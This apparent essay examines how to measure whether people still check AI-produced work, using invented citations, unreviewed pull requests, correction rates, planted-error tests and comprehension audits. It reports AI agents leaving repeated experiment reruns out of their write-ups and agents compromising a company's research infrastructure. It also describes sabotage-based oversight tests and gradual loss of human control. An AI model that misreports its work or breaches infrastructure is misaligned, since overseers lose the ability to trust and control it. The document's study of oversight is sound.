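If an unchecked passage has five references and each has a 2% chance of being invented, the chance d that at least one is invented is 9.6%. If every unchecked passage were like this, 2,446 affected papers would imply about 25,000 papers with unchecked AI text. The 2% and the five references are hypothetical, and real passages vary widely. The count also misses passages without references, whatever other errors they contain.

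The lack of an invented reference also doesn't show that someone checked a paper. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI helped with 89% of biomedical papers in December 2025, and a few weeks later one paper in 277 had an invented reference. Where AI-assisted papers had none, their authors could have checked the references, or the AI could have happened not to invent any.

An invented reference also does not prove that the text around it went unchecked. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, quotes the conference's board as saying that errors in references do not necessarily invalidate a paper. An author may have described a real work to a chatbot and asked only for a formatted reference. This explanation is plausible for a paper with one or two invented references, as 91% of the affected biomedical papers have, but much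 less so for a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fake.

### Why the count can fall while checking does not improve

The formula also shows why invented references are a poor measure of how checking changes over time. If newer models invent 0.2% of references instead of 2%, d falls from 9.6% to 1.0%. The same 25,000 unchecked papers would then include about 250 with an invented reference instead of 2,400, even though people check no more than before.

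Better tools are already reducing the rate of invented references without requiring a person to open the cited papers. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes systems in which the model writes only an identification number for a document it has retrieved. Ordinary code then replaces the number with the full reference, so the model cannot invent one. Tay tested 100 references from search-based tools and found that these tools almost never invent any. Comparing the output of several models also helps. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models on 69,557 references, and accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when it kept only references that at least three models agreed on.

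Automatic checks will remove many of the remaining errors before publication. One scan by Russinovich and colleagues cost about four cents per paper, and the ICLR conference has hired GPTZero to check submissions. arXiv may now ban authors for a year if an invented reference shows that they did not check AI-generated text, which gives them a new reason to run such checks themselves. But an author can avoid the ban by running a reference checker without reading the paper.

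Some invented references may also start to pass as real. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite the same title, so they would accept an invented one if enough authors copied it. The researchers found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

References to nonexistent works were still becoming more common in published biomedical papers in early 2026. Ma argues that better models may not end the problem, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using less reliable ones. If the count does fall, that alone will not show whether people have started checking their text or software has removed the evidence that they don't.

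Search-based tools can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not make. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than invented titles and harder to detect. A database search cannot find it because the paper exists, so a checker has to read the paper and compare it with the claim.

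## Which measurements would warn early that people are losing oversight

An early warning has to come while people can still change how they work. An invented reference in a published paper is evidence that nobody checked the reference, but that evidence comes too late to prevent the mistake. The share of code that AI writes would be a poor early warning, although companies already publish it and it has risen quickly.

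*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost zero to about 90%, so it can rise only about ten more points. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% and could still triple. Once AI writes nearly everything, a company could stop reviewing changes entirely without the AI-written share changing.

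### Why people might not notice

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, because people would gradually lose influence over the main systems of society. This could follow from current trends and incentives, without a hostile AI or any single transformative advance.

A research or engineering team that reads every AI-written change finishes later than a team that reads half of them. If nothing goes wrong, the slower team has little reason to keep reading everything, and each cut in review looks sensible on the evidence at the time. After enough cuts, nobody may know the code well enough to spot an error or refuse a change. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at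 raw code anymore."

One reply is that people have always relied on work they don't check themselves. Programmers trust the software that translates their code into machine instructions, and scientists trust their colleagues' measurements. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, compare AI to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. They add that AI systems could make fewer errors than people and keep detailed logs that could make their work easier to audit. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence assume AI progress continues uninterrupted. If the disruption were bad enough to interrupt that progress, people might have time to react.

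People can reasonably rely on colleagues and translation software because they can question the colleagues and test the software on programs whose correct output they know. AI agents are harder to rely on. When Owen and Bye asked two agents to invent a training technique, both reran nearly identical experiments, which could make a useless method look better by chance. One agent left the reruns out of its write-up, and the other mentioned them only in passing. The researchers had to check each result themselves. People can still delegate safely to such a system if they keep testing it and would notice when it fails, and researchers can measure whether they would notice.

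### What a good warning needs

Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". A measure that warns of a growing gap should meet five conditions:

- It changes before people lose control. A count of serious accidents does not.
- It concerns checking, not writing.
- It is hard to game. If a company rewards approvals, reviewers can approve changes without reading them.
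- It has a baseline, because people never checked everything before AI either.
- Outsiders can verify it, because a company has reasons to report good results.

None of these six candidates meets every condition:

| Measure | Does it change early? | How people could game it | Baseline from before AI | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review time per item | Yes | Leave a change open on the screen | Rarely recorded | Only with access to logs |
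| Share accepted with no human reader | Yes | Approve without reading | Old review records | Yes, roughly, for public code |
| Share of AI work checked only by AI | Yes | Add a quick human approval | Close to zero | Partly, for public code |
| Backlog of untested results | Yes, while people still insist on tests | Drop items from the list | Rare | Rarely |
| Human correction rate | Unclear, since it can fall for good or bad reasons | Make trivial corrections | Only since AI began doing the work | Only with access to logs |
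| Ability to explain or reproduce a result | Probably earliest of all | Study just before the test | None | Yes, if auditors can question staff |

### Review time and unread changes

Ma points out that a research community can filter out unreliable work only while the number of items, multiplied by the effort of checking each one, stays within its capacity. Suppose a team has 50 hours a day for review. If it receives 100 changes a day, reviewers can spend 30 minutes on each. If AI raises the number to 800, they have less than four minutes each.

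The team could also keep spending 30 minutes on each of 100 changes and accept the other 700 unread. The average would still be 3.75 minutes per change, so a company would also need to report the share of unread changes. Less time isn't always worse, because AI can also help people review. About 79% of developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. But even if this halved the time a proper review takes, the invented team could review only 200 of its 800 changes.

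In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied announced that engineers should double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. They had roughly done so by April 2026. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

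The decline in human review from 89% to 68% of pull requests understates how much unreviewed work grew, because the total number of pull requests also roughly tripled. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, people reviewed 89 and left 11 without human review. In the later period there were about 310 for every earlier 100, of which people reviewed 211 and left 99. The number that people reviewed therefore more than doubled, while the number without human review increased ninefold.

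Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. Some of those who approved without comment may still have read the changes carefully.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the share of pull requests with a human reviewer stayed near 80% among those with no sign of AI use. The share was usually somewhat lower among AI-assisted pull requests, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. But comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the others.

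Reviewers may have given about as much attention as before but spread it over nearly three times as much code. By the end, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the number of comments per line would have fallen to 1/2.83, or 35%, of its earlier level. The actual fall was close to that, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same pull requests.

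### Why stable reversals are weak reassurance

Developers can undo a bad change with another change, called a revert. If less human review had let many more errors through, reverts should have become more common. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Within 7 or 14 days of an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature.

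This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, as He and colleagues conclude, but it cannot rule out a slower one. Reverts do not capture security holes that nobody has found or code that has become hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice an error before reverting the change that caused it, so a team that understands its code less well may revert less. And the company may have used AI mainly for safer changes.

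The AI label was also a poor predictor of whether a person had reviewed a change. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. Human review declined across the company, so counting AI-written changes would not have shown which changes no one had reviewed.

### When only AI checks AI

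As human review declined, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Since 32% had no human review and 16% had no AI review, AI alone checked between 16% and 32% of pull requests, depending on how many had neither review.

Whether this is dangerous depends on what AI reviewers miss. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot site. Human engineers had let those bugs through, so the AI reviewer can catch bugs that people miss. But the test does not show that it could replace people, because Anthropic did not report how many bugs the AI reviewer would have missed among those that people caught. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may also overlook the kinds of errors it made when writing it.

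AI review does not seem to solve the problem of keeping up with code changes either, judging by the survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The study does not show that AI review made the problem worse, since developers may have turned to it because they already had too many changes to read.

### Backlogs in science

Scientists face a similar limit when they have to test ideas in a laboratory. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed scientists about how AI had changed their work. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week.

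Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments. Similarly, more commits on GitHub have produced few extra releases. Among the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

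A growing backlog of untested hypotheses is an early sign of strain, but not of lost oversight. An untested hypothesis does no harm as long as everyone treats it as untested. The danger comes when researchers start accepting hypotheses without testing them, which would shrink the backlog. A smaller backlog is therefore good news only if the number of completed tests has kept up.

The checking times are hard to interpret because there is no baseline. A scientist who spends a quarter of the saved time on checks may be careful or may have an unreliable tool. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. Repeating the survey with the same people would be more informative, especially if the researchers also asked them how many AI results they had used without checking.

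### Correction rates and planted errors

Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, even on the most open-ended tasks. It treats this as evidence that the code works. But people correct only the errors they notice:

correction rate = error rate × chance of catching an error

Suppose AI makes an error in 20% of changes and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. They correct 12% of changes and miss errors in 8%. A year later, the correction rate has fallen to 4%. Either of these explanations would fit:

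| | Error rate | Chance of catching an error | Correction rate | Changes with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 60% | 12% | 8% |
| Second year, if AI improved | 6.7% | 60% | 4% | 2.7% |
| Second year, if checking weakened | 20% | 20% | 4% | 16% |

The correction rate is the same in both cases, but missed errors fall by two thirds in one and double in the other.

Claude has surely improved, since it also does much better on tests with fixed correctness checks. But the falling correction rate cannot show whether people still check its work as well as they did before. Anthropic's success rate for Claude's coding sessions has the same weakness. On the most open-ended tasks, it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, and one requirement is that the person did not need to correct the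 work. If both the person and the judge miss an error, the session counts as a success.

A company could test the two explanations by secretly planting known errors in some of the changes that reviewers receive, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before anyone uses the code. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%, and a 4% correction rate implies that AI makes errors in 6.7% of changes. If they catch only 10, their catch rate is about 20%, and the implied error rate is also 20%. Fifty planted errors are too few to measure the catch rate precisely, but enough to distinguish a 60% catch rate from a 20% one.

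The planted errors would have to resemble the ones AI makes. A misspelled variable is easier to catch than a plausible experiment that answers the wrong question, so a test full of easy errors would make reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more closely, which would be useful if the company ran it all the time. Conferences could run the same test with flawed papers, since an estimate of how many reviews AI writes does not show whether reviewers would catch a mistake.

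The closest published proposal is oversight red-teaming, one of Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics. A company would instruct an AI to sabotage research in a closed copy of its systems, for example by inserting a backdoor or manipulating test results, and count how many attempts its oversight catches. This test covers deliberate sabotage but not ordinary mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues object that it emphasises automated oversight more than what the people involved understand. A company could address both points by adding ordinary errors to the test and reporting separate counts for what people caught and what software caught.

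### Asking people to explain the work

People may stop understanding a system well before anything breaks. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

They propose testing this kind of understanding with comprehension audits. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a new training method, and gives the people responsible for it little notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without asking an AI for the answers. At least one of them must be able to answer for each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the industry could.

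If a fraction r of a company's projects would fail and the auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if only 5% would fail. Even if all 17 projects pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%.

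Audits are harder to game than counts of approvals, because the auditor can ask unexpected follow-up questions. But no company has tried them, and nobody knows how many projects would have failed one before AI. A three-month pilot with 22 audits would also take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. A team can understand its work perfectly and still be wrong, so audits cannot replace tests of the result, such as having someone outside the team reproduce it.

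The share of changes that no person reads is the easiest of these measures to start with, because many companies already have the records. Companies could plant errors to test whether the remaining reviews work, and run a few audits to check whether people understand what they approve. If the share of unread changes stayed flat while reviewers caught fewer planted errors, a company would know that its reviews had become a formality.

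### How AI companies propose to measure automation

Recent proposals for measuring the automation of AI research include some of these ideas. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how many defects AI-generated work contains at each level of human review. They rate the defect measure among the hardest to put in place, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper.

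In September 2026, the two companies published their own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents' working time, their success rates, and how often people step in.

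| Proposal | Amount of work AI does | Quality of human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Researchers' time, staff numbers, computing power | Defects by level of review, sabotage caught in tests |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that AI performs | Ability to oversee and intervene in agents' actions |
| OpenAI | Agents' working time compared with people's | How often people intervene in successful tasks |
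| Bodkin and colleagues | None | Audits of understanding, comments on code, time spent inspecting AI work |

The companies' figures measure how much work AI does more than how people check it. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, by Anthropic's own count. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. The person could approve the result without understanding it.

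By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio at least gives an upper limit on the time people can spend checking agents' work. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking would have about two and a half hours for each eight hours of agent work, and agents can produce far more in eight hours than a person can.

OpenAI also reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is evidence of active supervision, but a fall in the rate would be as hard to interpret as Anthropic's correction rate. A person can also intervene because a program crashed, without having read any of its code.

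Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations monitor its measures from inside the company. An earlier outside review suggests this would help. METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can affect the result of a small survey.

### Thresholds that require a decision

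A measurement does little good if nobody has to act on it, because managers can explain away each bad result. A company can make this harder by setting a threshold in advance at which it must act. For example, it could decide that if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors in a month, it will stop merging AI-written changes to critical systems until the reviewers' catch rate improves.

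Without an early trigger, a developer may respond only after some control has failed, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. In July, it temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. A threshold that restricts one model may also shift work to others. When OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model in August, computing power for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline.

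Anthropic has a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which its models improve. On 2 November, the company wrote in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic filed a second amendment eight days later, stating that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before the second amendment, Anthropic had written in a safety document that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

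Acting on a forecast makes the warning earlier, but outsiders cannot easily check what a company expects. The warning may still have come too late, since METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold. The threshold also tracks how fast a company progresses, not whether people can check the work. A company could double its pace while people still understand everything important, or it could lose track of its own code without speeding up.

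Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety policy at a leading AI company that requires the people responsible to show that they understand what they are building before they develop it further. They propose that a failed audit should pause any release that depends on the work until the team can explain it, and that repeated failures should suspend the unit's right to release anything.

Some AI researchers doubt that precise limits can work. In a survey of 25 researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk people worry about. This is a fair criticism of any single number, since catching 49% of planted errors is barely different from catching 51%. But a company that waits for a less arbitrary sign may end up acting only after an incident, as OpenAI did.
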